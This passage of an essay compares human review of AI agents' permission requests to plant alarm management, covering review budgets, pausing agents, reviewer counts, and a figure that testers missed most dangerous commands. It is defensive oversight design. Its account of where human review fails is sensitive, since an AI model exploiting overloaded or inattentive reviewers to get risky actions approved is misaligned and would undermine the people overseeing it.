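A team can get most of the benefit of a hard limit without preventing agents from asking for permission. It can cap optional questions for each task and leave permission requests uncapped. When the reviewer is over budget, the system can limit the number of working agents by pausing low-priority ones at a safe point and not starting new tasks.

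Pausing also limits the backlog. Suppose the 20 agents each work for an hour between questions and stop until they get an answer. At most 20 requests can be waiting, because a waiting agent sends no more. But the reviewer still answers only six an hour, so each agent gets an answer every three hours and 20 minutes on average. It works for one of those hours and waits for the rest, so about 14 of the 20 agents are idle at any moment.

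Idle agents are expensive, so managers will want them working again. But if the agents carried on without waiting, the overload would show up as hurried approvals, which are harder to see than idle time. When managers can see the overload, they can clearly choose between hiring reviewers, reducing escalations and running about six agents instead of 20.

### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

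Engineers define an alarm in advance, so a review team can record the likely cause and the right response before anyone needs them. An agent writes its escalation on the spot, perhaps about a situation nobody foresaw. The reviewer has to work out the question before answering it, and may have only the facts the agent included. A faulty sensor can also mislead an operator, but a technician can test it against a known pressure or level. To check an agent's account, the reviewer has to look at the files, messages or logs behind it.

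The standards' target rates don't transfer directly to AI agents because response times differ. Operators on a simulator answered an alarm in about 19 seconds, while a reviewer may need an hour for a large code change. Dividing the available time by the time each response takes works in both settings, but each team has to measure its own response time.

Most agents can pause when their reviewers are overloaded. An agent editing a document can wait until Monday, whereas a reactor keeps heating while the operator reads the alarm list. This difference is the main reason a team can limit escalations more strictly than a plant can limit alarms. Agents doing something that continues without them, such as driving in traffic or talking to a customer on the phone, are exceptions. They need either reviewers who keep time free for them or enough authority to reach a safe stopping point on their own.

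The number of agents can also grow much faster than the number of alarms or reviewers. A plant adds alarms when it adds equipment, and good practice requires someone to approve each one. Starting another 80 agents may take one command. With 100 agents and one reviewer, the budget of six questions an hour allows each agent about one question every 17 hours. Keeping the original 0.3 questions an hour per agent would take five reviewers. Starting a large batch of agents should therefore go through something like a plant's management of change process, in which someone confirms that there are enough reviewers to handle the agents' questions.

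Finally, the available evidence doesn't justify relying on reviewers as much as plants rely on their operators. A plant may assume that an alarm and its operator fail one time in ten, while Anthropic's testers missed about six out of seven dangerous commands. A trained reviewer with a manageable load might do far better, but a team shouldn't assume so until it has tested its own people. Until then, it should rely on sandboxes and automatic blocks for any action with unacceptable consequences.
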